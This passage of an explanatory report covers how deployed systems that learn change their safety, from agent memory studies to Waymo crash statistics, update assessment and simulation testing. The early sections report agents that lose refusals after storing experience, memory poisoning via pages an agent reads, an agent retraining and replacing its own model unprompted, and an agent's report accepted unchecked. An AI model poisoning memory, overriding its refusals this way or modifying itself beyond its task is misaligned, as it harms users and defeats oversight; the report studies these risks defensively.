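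The completion rate could also fall because the agent retrieves only three entries, and a stored refusal may displace one that explains how to do the task. Developers would need to know which cause is responsible, because recording the reason for each refusal could help an agent distinguish the two password requests but wouldn't restore missing instructions.

### When agents change their tools, workflow or weights

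Shao and colleagues studied more kinds of change, testing each one separately. To test memory, they had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from ordinary programming tasks over three rounds, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 159 of them before it had stored any strategies and 87 afterwards. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, so fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused led to working malicious code.

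| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory | Unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons |
| Xiong and colleagues | Memory | Storing everything clearly reduced accuracy in two of three agents |
| Shao and colleagues | Memory | Refusals of malicious requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Tools | Agents reused their own tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases |
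| Shao and colleagues | Workflow | Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights | Safety scores fell in every model that trained on data it had generated |

The tool tests gave agents pairs of tasks in which, for example, an agent might first write a tool for unpacking archives and then receive an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the tool itself was vulnerable in an average of 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. These figures measure how often agents reused tools unsafely, not whether they became less safe over time.

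The workflow result came from a program that searched for the best sequence of steps for solving coding problems. The sequence it found generates three answers and combines them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request can be the most dangerous.

The changes to weights resemble emergent misalignment, except that the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An agent may even start retraining a model on its own. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the AI lab Irregular asked a coding agent to fix an application's wrong answers, and the agent retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent.

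### Poisoned memory

An attacker can exploit the same process by getting an agent to save a false lesson or a malicious tool, for instance from a web page or document it reads. The entry can keep influencing the agent after the page is gone, and it can affect other users if they share the memory. Unlike someone who poisons training data, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the developers to retrain the model. Even a single poisoned entry among 10,000 can fill one of the three places in the prompt whenever a closely matching request arrives.

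Shao and colleagues measured how often agents accept malicious tools. They hid harmful code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a reusable tool. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious of six models, refused 27 of the 371, while GPT-4o refused one. When the researchers told the agent to assess each sample's safety and refuse unsafe ones, Qwen3-235B refused 69%, so it would still have accepted over 100 malicious tools. The test covers only whether the agent saves the tool, and other safeguards might stop the code from running later.

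Agents can also pass bad practices to one another. *Agents of Chaos* lists this among the failures observed in its live test.

### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Every request in these safety tests is dangerous, whereas most real requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 requests to a web agent is harmful, an increase of 13 percentage points, as with GPT-4o on BrowserART, would mean 13 more harmful actions per 100,000 requests. That may be negligible for a small shop, but a service with millions of users would have many such cases.

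Some tests also use memories designed to mislead. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past experience favoured a bad action. In one, the memory led a medical agent to offer reassurance and suggest deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the bad action in more than 60% of cases, though no model did so without the memory. The test did not measure how often ordinary use produces such misleading memories.

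The household results partly measure ability, because an agent that cannot carry out a dangerous task counts as safe. This probably explains why Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, had the lowest unsafe rate in the household tests and the highest on BrowserART. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the retrieved experience mainly fixed the format of the agent's plan, so the agent had not necessarily been cautious before. People living with a household robot would still be at greater risk, because the robot could now carry out dangerous tasks that it previously could not.

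The household prompt that Zhao and colleagues print also contains no instruction to refuse dangerous tasks, and it encourages the agent to try even if objects are missing. A commercial product with explicit safety rules might do better. But the longest run lasted a little over 800 steps, and a deployed agent might accumulate experience for years.

### Do stronger models resist the effect?

A model that starts out safer than others can remain safer even as it gets worse. After receiving the memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved unsafely in 23% of BrowserART cases, a lower rate than any other model had without memory. But its rate had grown by about a third, as had GPT-4o's. In the household setting, Claude ended with the highest rate of unsafe behavior of all seven models.

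Model size gave no consistent protection either. The four Qwen3 models, which range from 8 billion to 235 billion weights, all worsened by 11 to 14 points on BrowserART. The largest worsened most on Agent-SafetyBench but least in the household tests. GPT-5 had the lowest unsafe rate in the tests with misleading histories, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a leading model at the time, had the highest. Qwen3-Coder-480B started with a nearly perfect refusal score, but its refusals fell by almost half.

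None of the three studies includes a model released in 2026, so newer models may be better at deciding when a stored example doesn't apply. The evidence so far suggests that developers should test for this skill instead of inferring it from a model's general ability or its safety without memory.

### Can people find and delete the bad entries?

Deleting a bad memory entry is easy, but someone has to identify it first. Xiong and colleagues tested several rules for what to save and delete. Under one saving rule, a language model judged whether each output was good enough to save. Under a stricter one, which stood in for a careful human reviewer, each output was checked against the correct answer. The deletion rule removed an entry if the agent had retrieved it several times and the results were poor on average. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

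| Memory rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Save everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Save what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, and delete using its judgements | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Save what passes the strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, and delete using the strict check | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

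Deletion improved all three agents when the check was strict. But when a language model judged the outcomes, deletion made two of the three worse, because it sometimes removed useful entries. The benefit depends on a reliable measure of the outcome, which a deployed agent may not have. A strict check on Ash would have meant looking in the inbox for the email instead of accepting Ash's report, but few tasks are that easy to verify.

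Smaller memories can work just as well. By also removing entries that the agent rarely retrieved, the researchers cut the health-records memory from 1,012 entries to 248, while accuracy rose to 42.9%. A person could realistically review that many entries.

Reviewing entries works less well against the problem that Zhao and colleagues found. A reviewer would have no reason to delete advice to locate an object before using it, and a check on outcomes would keep it because it came from a successful task. But together, such entries can make the agent less safe when it gets a harmful request. Developers can detect this by testing the agent on the same harmful requests with and without its memory, as the researchers did.

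They can also limit how much the memory influences the agent. In household tests with Qwen3-14B, agents that retrieved seven or nine entries were consistently less safe than those that retrieved one or three. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. The coding agent then refused 107 of the 160 malicious requests instead of 87, and successful attacks fell from 33 to 21. In the tests with misleading histories, the average rate of bad actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. These gains are useful for a sentence or two of instructions, but they recover less than half of the safety the agents had lost.

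Deleting one entry may not be enough if it influenced later ones. If the shop removes the jacket conversation, the parcel conversation remains and still biases the agent towards refunds. A provenance record would help. It logs where each entry came from and which older entries were in the prompt when the agent produced it, so the shop could find and remove the jacket conversation and every entry derived from it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend logs that reveal tampering and expiry rules for sensitive data. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself and saved versions that developers can restore. They did not test how much harm these measures prevent.

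Restoring an old version is simpler than tracing each memory derived from a bad one, but it discards everything useful the agent has learned since. If the shop discovers a bad refund from round 55 only in round 100, it loses 45 rounds of lessons. Without a log, it might not know which version to restore.

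## Does learning in the field make systems safer on balance?

Developers could prevent the harms of learning by never letting a deployed system learn, but the system would then keep making mistakes it could have learned to avoid.

### The case for learning in use

Developers can't foresee every hazard, because there are so many rare ones. Suppose a robotaxi would mishandle 1,000 situations, and meets each of them once in 100 million miles on average. A test programme of one million miles would reveal only about ten of them. On the road, the 1,000 situations together would cause a failure every 100,000 miles on average.

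If the developers never changed the software, the fleet would fail about 1,000 times in its first 100 million miles and another 1,000 times in the next 100 million. If they fixed each fault perfectly as soon as it appeared, the fleet would fail about 632 times in the first period and about 233 times in the second. The software's own driving also leads it into situations that recordings of skilled humans don't include, which is why DAgger works.

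A frozen system performs worse as the world changes, and retraining on correct labels clearly helped in the intensive-care simulations by Adam and colleagues. The standard a system has to meet can change too. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) note that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. At that pace, a robotaxi frozen at a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would lose that advantage in about nine years. But the decline has not continued, and the US rate was about 1.2 in 2024.

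Lessons also spread further through fleet learning than they do among people. A driver who narrowly misses a cyclist may become more careful, but a fix based on one robotaxi's error can protect cars that have never encountered the situation.

Waymo cites another RAND study in favour of early deployment. It found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument holds even if the cars never improve, provided they are safer than human drivers at release. Otherwise, the public accepts extra risk now in return for an improvement that may not come.

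### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows Waymo's figures for crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

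The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

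Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, regardless of fault, compared with about 1,024 expected from the benchmark. Accounting only for chance, the reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%. The range for crashes with a serious injury or death is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because there were only about three, compared with 58 expected. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

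The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, which made up almost half of their injury crashes.

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that the largest reduction was again at intersections.

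Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. The study found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Newer vehicles alone are therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage.

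The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, also found an advantage, though a smaller and less consistent one. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts 64 crashes that the researchers judged a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall, but only 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

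In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The 35% and 90% figures differ partly because the first covers all reportable crashes and the second only injury crashes, but also because they use different human benchmarks. After adjusting for busy districts, Waymo uses a San Francisco benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix.

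IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for its competitors. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

All these comparisons use average human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard. The figures also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

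### Did learning cause the low crash rate?

A robotaxi could have a low crash rate even if it had never learned from its errors in use, because it has sensors on all sides, is never impaired by alcohol, keeps to the speed limit, and drives only where its operator chooses. Crediting field learning requires showing that later versions are safer than earlier ones under similar conditions, and that lessons from the field caused the improvement.

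Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases, because separating them by release would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. But comparing the June 2026 figures with those in Waymo's earlier edition, which covers 170.7 million miles to December 2025, roughly shows the trend.

| Crashes per million miles | Total to December 2025 | Total to June 2026 | Added miles only (calculated) |
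|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 0.67 | About 0.61 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 0.29 | About 0.32 |

The injury rate fell by about 15% and the airbag rate rose by about 13%, but both changes are small enough to be chance. The later edition also adds Atlanta, which changes the mix of cities. The figures are therefore compatible with safety improving slowly, staying the same or declining slightly.

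Companies with experience on the same streets can also have very different crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while its competitor Cruise had a much higher one. Cruise had driven fewer driverless miles, about 750,000 compared with Waymo's one million, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

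Evidence that an update caused an improvement is stronger for products that can be tested on many users at once. Cursor compared versions of Composer on live users, so it could attribute the small improvement to the new training. A robotaxi company could compare two releases on similar routes, but crashes are so rare that the test would take far longer.

### When fixes add new faults

Reliability growth is the gradual fall in a system's failure rate as developers find and remove faults. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so early fixes usually bring the largest gains. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied models of this process to 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They tracked how often human drivers took over from the software while Waymo kept updating it.

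They found that the models could be useful for planning tests. But a later paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), argues against basing safety decisions on such trends. One reason for caution is that a smooth downward trend is weak evidence of how the next update will perform, since that update may contain a new fault.

A simple model shows when fixing faults reduces harm. Suppose a fault causes an amount of harm h each month and a fix removes it. With probability p, the fix also adds a new fault that is k times as harmful. The expected change in monthly harm is

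−h + p × k × h = −h(1 − pk)

Harm therefore falls on average only if p × k is below 1. If one fix in five adds a fault, p is 0.2 and k must be below 5. The table shows what happens if the original fault caused 10 incidents a month.

| k | Incidents from a new fault, if one appears | Average change per fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 a month | −8 |
| 3 | 30 a month | −4 |
| 5 | 50 a month | 0 |
| 10 | 100 a month | +10 |

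Even in the last row, four fixes in five work perfectly. If the developers reviewed five fixes, they would have a 33% chance of finding no new fault, even though the fixes were making the system more dangerous on average.

The value of k is likely to rise as a system improves. Suppose a newly added fault typically causes five incidents a month. Removing an early fault that causes 20 incidents a month gives a k of 0.25, while later removing a rare fault that causes one incident every two months gives a k of 10. With p at 0.2, each fix adds an average of one incident a month, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than that. Developers who work equally carefully throughout could therefore make a system safer at first but more dangerous once it is mature.

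They can lower p by testing more thoroughly before release. They can also reduce the harm from new faults by finding and removing them quickly, because a fault that lasts three days does a tenth of the harm of one that lasts a month. For a rare fault, keeping the cars away from the situation that triggers it may be safer than changing the software.

The value of p for robotaxi software isn't public. Research on conventional programs, such as a 2011 study by Zuoning Yin and colleagues of faulty fixes in operating systems, is an imperfect guide because programmers can't read a retrained network's weights the way they can read the lines of code that a fix changes.

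### Why an update weakens old evidence

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far an autonomous fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. For comparison, they used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

1. If a car's true death rate is F, its chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F.
2. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.
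3. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a car with this death rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record, so Rⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(R) ≈ 2.996/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

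Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to 275 million, but it doesn't answer the question. The calculation requires a record without any deaths and assumes a constant death rate. Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software, and each update may have changed the rate.

In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove nearly four million miles a week. A software release that stayed in service for eight weeks would cover about 31 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the release's death rate was below about nine times the human rate.

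Comparing the injury records of two software releases is slow. At Waymo's current injury rate, each release would have to drive about 55 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting that the newer one had halved the rate. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1.75 billion miles per release. Crash statistics can therefore reveal a very bad update but can't confirm that a typical, small update has improved safety.

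### How much credit can a new version inherit?

If every update reset the mileage count to zero, a frequently updated car could never reach 275 million miles. But counting all the old miles assumes that the update did not make the car less safe. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and other researchers have developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates these probabilities with the results. Few assessors can justify a probability for every rate. With the conservative method, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs.

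In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 90% confident before road tests that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is slightly less safe than human drivers. The odds that the car is at least as safe as they are would then be 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and 69 million such miles are enough to reach 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence would need 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

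Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles without a death and the developers replace it with version B. The number of further death-free miles B must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles needed for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% therefore adds 19 million miles to the distance B needs to drive. In the worst case, A was almost perfect and B is slightly worse than a human driver. A's clean record can't rule this out, because an almost perfect car would also have a clean record. If the assessor isn't certain about B, a very long clean record for A can increase the number of miles B needs, because it makes this worst case more plausible.

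In the last row, B needs more miles than A did, despite A's good record, because B's assessment starts from a weaker assumption. A's assessment began with 90% confidence that A was at least 100 times safer than people, while for B the assessor assumes only that it is probably no worse than A. If independent evidence about B's design justified the same initial confidence, B could qualify from scratch after 69 million miles.

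The simple model of faulty fixes shows how demanding the first two rows are. If one fix in five adds a fault more harmful than the one it removes, a release with a single fix has an 80% chance of being no worse than its predecessor. To claim 99%, the company would need strong evidence that it catches nearly all such faults before release.

Past experience can also count in part after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that drives through winter and then into summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because fewer of its driving situations are hazardous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter replace about 120 in summer. They leave software updates for later work, so this ratio can't be applied to a new release.

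Another approach, which Bishop, Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo call confidence bootstrapping, starts from a more modest claim. A company first operates on a small scale, and safe operation then justifies a larger one. For example, if an assessor is 90% confident that a version is practically free of some dangerous fault, the worst-case chance of an accident from that fault is 10%. After 10 million miles without such an accident, the worst-case chance is 2.6% over the next 10 million miles and 7.3% over the next 100 million. This supports gradual expansion, but an update between stages again raises the question of how much credit the new version should get for the old version's safe operation.

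### Why shared errors matter more in a fleet

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. This approximation is better for human drivers than for cars with identical software, which are much more likely to fail in the same way in the same situation. Human drivers differ in their habits, eyesight and judgement, although their errors are not fully independent, since ice or a confusing junction can cause many of them to make mistakes on the same day.

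If 3,000 drivers encounter a new type of traffic signal on the same morning, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it, about three will misread it. More than ten will do so on only about 3 in 10,000 such mornings. If the vehicles instead share software, there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software misreads the signal, in which case all 3,000 vehicles get it wrong. The average is still three errors per morning, but the errors happen all at once, which makes it harder for emergency services and remote operators to cope.

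Shared errors also make a clean record less informative. If a fleet has driven 200 million miles, none of them in snow, its record is almost no evidence of how it handles snow, however many cars took part. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison get little or no snow. A population of human drivers would include some who had learned to drive in snow elsewhere.

A company with a larger fleet discovers a shared fault sooner, but this only partly offsets the danger. Suppose an update causes one incident per million miles, and the company notices after four incidents and takes another three weeks to fix the fault.

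| Fleet's weekly mileage | Time to notice | Incidents before notice | Incidents during repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 week | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 40 million | Less than a day | 4 | 120 | 124 |

The company with the larger fleet notices a fault ten times as quickly but has nearly eight times as many incidents, because the repair takes just as long. It can avoid most of those incidents by restoring the previous version or stopping the cars within hours. Restoring the previous version works only if that version is still safe to use, and stopping thousands of cars at once can block roads.

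## How do developers test a system that keeps changing?

Crash statistics accumulate too slowly to judge most updates, and repairing a whole fleet can take weeks, so developers try to catch new faults before release. They turn past failures into tests and run each new version through all of them.

### From one failure to a set of tests

Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a one-way street when a van pulls up and blocks the ramp in the far kerb. The robot stops, as it normally should for an obstacle, but this leaves it in the road. An approaching driver swerves and just misses it.

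The developers rebuild the scene in a simulator from the robot's log and run the old software in it. If the simulated robot doesn't stop in the road as the real one did, the reconstruction is missing something important, and a new version of the software that does well in it may still fail on the street.

Next, the developers vary the scene. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and is 4 metres from the kerb it left, and the car is 40 metres away. At 20 mph, the car arrives in about 4.5 seconds, so the robot has just enough time to return to the kerb. At 30 mph, the car arrives in about 3 seconds, and the robot would be safer pulling in behind the van. They also vary the light, the van's position and whether the driver brakes, and someone has to work out the right action for each variation.

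They also need cases in which stopping is right.

| Situation | Right action | Old version (stops when blocked) | Overcorrected version (never stops in the road) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the road, van blocks the ramp, car approaching | Keep moving | Fails | Passes |
| On the pavement, van blocks the ramp | Wait | Passes | Passes |
| In the road, child runs in front of the robot | Stop | Passes | Fails |
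| In the road, cyclist about to cross its path | Stop | Passes | Fails |

If the developers tested only variations of the original near miss, the overcorrected version would pass them all.

Tests with school buses also need both cases where the car must stop and cases where it need not. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus. It had to wait because, according to the NTSB, the street had no divider. Texas law does not require drivers to stop for a bus on the other side of a divided road, and a car that learned to stop for every school bus in view could stop in a fast lane.

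The tests must also cover the people who advise the cars, since a remote agent's wrong answer led to that violation. A useful set of tests would include wrong, late and missing answers. Waymo's recall report says the November fix went out "following successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests. Developers can also reconstruct later incidents as test cases. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one from 19 December 2025, in which a Waymo car appeared to slow down but not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

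### Too many combinations to try

If the robot's developers list ten conditions, such as light, rain and the car's speed, and choose five values for each, they get 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per simulation, 1,000 computers could run them all in about a week, which a large company might afford for an important release. With 15 conditions, the same computers would take 58 years.

Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Suppose there are three conditions, each with two values: dry or wet, day or night, and van or no van. Four of the eight combinations are enough:

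- dry, day, no van
- dry, night, van
- wet, day, van
- wet, night, no van

The four tests pair each value of a condition with every value of the other two conditions. But none of them includes a van on a wet night, so a robot that fails only in that combination passes all four.

Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, list the best limits then known on how small one can be. These are the figures for ten conditions with five values each:

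| What the tests must include | Smallest possible number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | Between 29 and 36 |
| Every combination of three | Between 145 and 185 |
| Every combination of four | Between 725 and 1,245 |
| Every combination of five | Between 3,625 and 8,169 |
| Every combination of all ten | 9,765,625 |

A few dozen tests can therefore cover every pair. But any three conditions have 125 combinations of values, and 36 tests can cover at most 36 of them, so at least 71% go untested.

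Pairwise tests also miss failures that occur only between the chosen values or under conditions that nobody listed. Testing a car at 20 and 30 mph won't reveal a fault that appears only at 26 mph. Tests that included a school bus but no other priority vehicle, such as a city bus waiting behind the car, might not have triggered the fault that Waymo reported to NHTSA.

### Searching for failures

Developers can have a program search for failures instead of spreading tests evenly. The program simulates a crossing and measures how close the robot and the car come. It then changes the scene slightly, runs it again and keeps the change if the gap shrinks. Over a series of runs, the gap might fall from 3 metres to 1 metre and then to zero.

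This works when near misses lead towards failures. It works less well for a rule such as waiting for a school bus, because a car that will wait and a car that is about to set off look the same until one moves. The developers would need a measure from inside the software, such as how close it came to classifying the car as blocking the bus.

A search can also produce collisions that nobody could have avoided, such as one with a cyclist who falls directly in front of the robot. To help judge such cases, developers can compare the software with a competent human. Waymo's *reference driver* (2026) describes ReD, a model that simulates a careful and competent driver. The company uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. An earlier Waymo model focused on when an attentive person would react to a threat, while ReD simulates the whole decision process. A model used only to assess crash avoidance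 won't flag a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

Searching shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. To estimate that, developers can use risk-weighted sampling, in which they test dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. Suppose a child runs in front of the robot on one crossing in 10,000, and the robot hits the child in 10% of these cases. In 10,000 ordinary simulated crossings, the developers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no collision. If they instead simulate 1,000 crossings in which a child runs out, they should see about 100 collisions. Multiplying this 10% collision rate by the 1-in-10,000 chance that a child runs out gives one collision per 100,000 crossings.

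The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequency is. If children run out on one crossing in 1,000 near a school, the true risk there is ten times the estimate. Developers can also give more weight to cases with worse consequences, so that a rare collision with a child gets more tests than a common one with a bollard.

### Keeping old failures as tests

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun on every new version. When they fix a failure, they add the case and its variations to the suite, so that a later update can't bring the failure back unnoticed. They compare versions case by case because a better average can hide new failures.

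A test suite is useful only if someone keeps it working and acts on the results. The Gradient's *Lessons From Deploying Deep Learning To Production*, by the engineer Peter Gao, describes the first machine-learning model that Cruise put on its cars. Testers noticed problems, but the engineers didn't investigate for three months. When they did, they found that changes elsewhere in the code had broken the scripts for training and checking the model.

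Gao also gives evidence for field learning. After the team added labelled examples of rainy days and green traffic cones, both rare in its data, the model handled them better. He estimates that careful selection of rare or difficult cases solved about 90% of the problems. One colleague retrained a model every week and released the new version after a "quick double-check". Gao says the results always improved, but a quick check would probably miss a new failure in a rare situation.

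Chance complicates the comparison, because the same software can succeed in one run and fail in the next if the simulated traffic or its own decisions vary. If a robot fails a case 5% of the time, developers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Chance also causes false alarms. If 10,000 cases each fail at random 1% of the time, about 99 will go from pass to fail from one run to the next, even when nobody has changed the software. Developers can repeat those cases to find out which failures are real.

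A new failure doesn't always rule out a release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, describe the decision to release as an assessment of the remaining risk, so a minor new fault could be acceptable if the release also removes a serious one.

### Why a replayed recording can mislead

In replay, also called open-loop simulation, developers run the new software on sensor data from an earlier drive. This tests perception well because the recorded images are real. Developers can check, for example, whether the new version detects the van sooner.

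But recorded road users can't respond to a changed decision. Waymo (2026) calls replay insufficient for this reason and compares it to stepping into a video in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". The results can be wrong in either direction:

- In the recording, the robot stands in the road and the driver swerves towards the kerb it came from. The new version goes back to that kerb. In the replay, the car still swerves and hits it, although a real driver would have seen the robot move and steered differently.
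- In another recording, a driver slows down for a robot standing in the road. The new version waits on the pavement and sets off two seconds later. In the replay, the car still slows, so the robot crosses safely. A real driver would have had no reason to slow down.

The recorded camera images also become wrong once the new version moves differently, because they show only the view from where the robot actually was.

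In closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts to the robot. If the robot goes back, the simulated driver adjusts, so developers can follow a decision through to its consequences. Waymo also values this kind of simulation because it can create rare events before the cars meet them. Its cars cover billions of virtual miles, according to the company's announcement of its World Model, a program that generates driving scenes (Waymo, 2026). In one example, the simulation first follows a recorded incident in which a vehicle drives the wrong way, then continues with camera and lidar (laser scanner) images that the program generates as the Waymo car takes evasive action.

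### How accurate are the simulators?

A closed-loop simulation depends on assumptions about how people behave. If simulated drivers always brake for a robot, a robot that moves out in front of them will look safe.

Developers can check a simulator by comparing its road users with real ones. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark, gives simulators recorded traffic scenes to continue. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that the score is based on how likely the real behaviour is under the simulator's predictions. The score covers how road users move, whether they keep to the road layout and how they interact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds that each simulation lasts eight seconds and that the data set contains over 570 hours of driving in six US cities.

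An eight-second simulation can cover a lane change, but a school bus often stops for longer. Most recorded driving is also uneventful, so a simulator scored against it could do well even if it poorly predicts how people react to a robot stranded in the road.

A more direct check is to run the same driving software in reality and in simulation. *Cam2Sim* (2026) did this in a real scenario, in a standard simulator and in a simulation that used images from a reconstruction of the real scene. The software consistently failed in the standard simulator but completed every run in the reconstruction, where its path was closer to its real-world path. Developers who relied on the standard simulator might have tried to repair software that worked. These results are preliminary and don't show whether the reconstruction would also reproduce a real failure.

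Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, claims a much more general result. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a realism score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World. This is the company's own figure, and its usefulness depends on what it measures. For example, if a vehicle fails 3 of 1,000 real tests and its simulator predicts a pass every time, the simulator is right 99.7% of the time but misses every failure. Waymo calls its World Model "hyper-realistic", a claim that is even harder to evaluate without comparing the model's predictions with real drives.

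A simulator that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that simulated conditions must match real ones closely enough for the particular task, and that developers must check this against real data. For instance, simulated rain could look realistic in camera images but scatter a lidar's laser pulses incorrectly. Developers could then use the simulator to test how the car reads traffic lights with its cameras, but not how far away it detects pedestrians by lidar.

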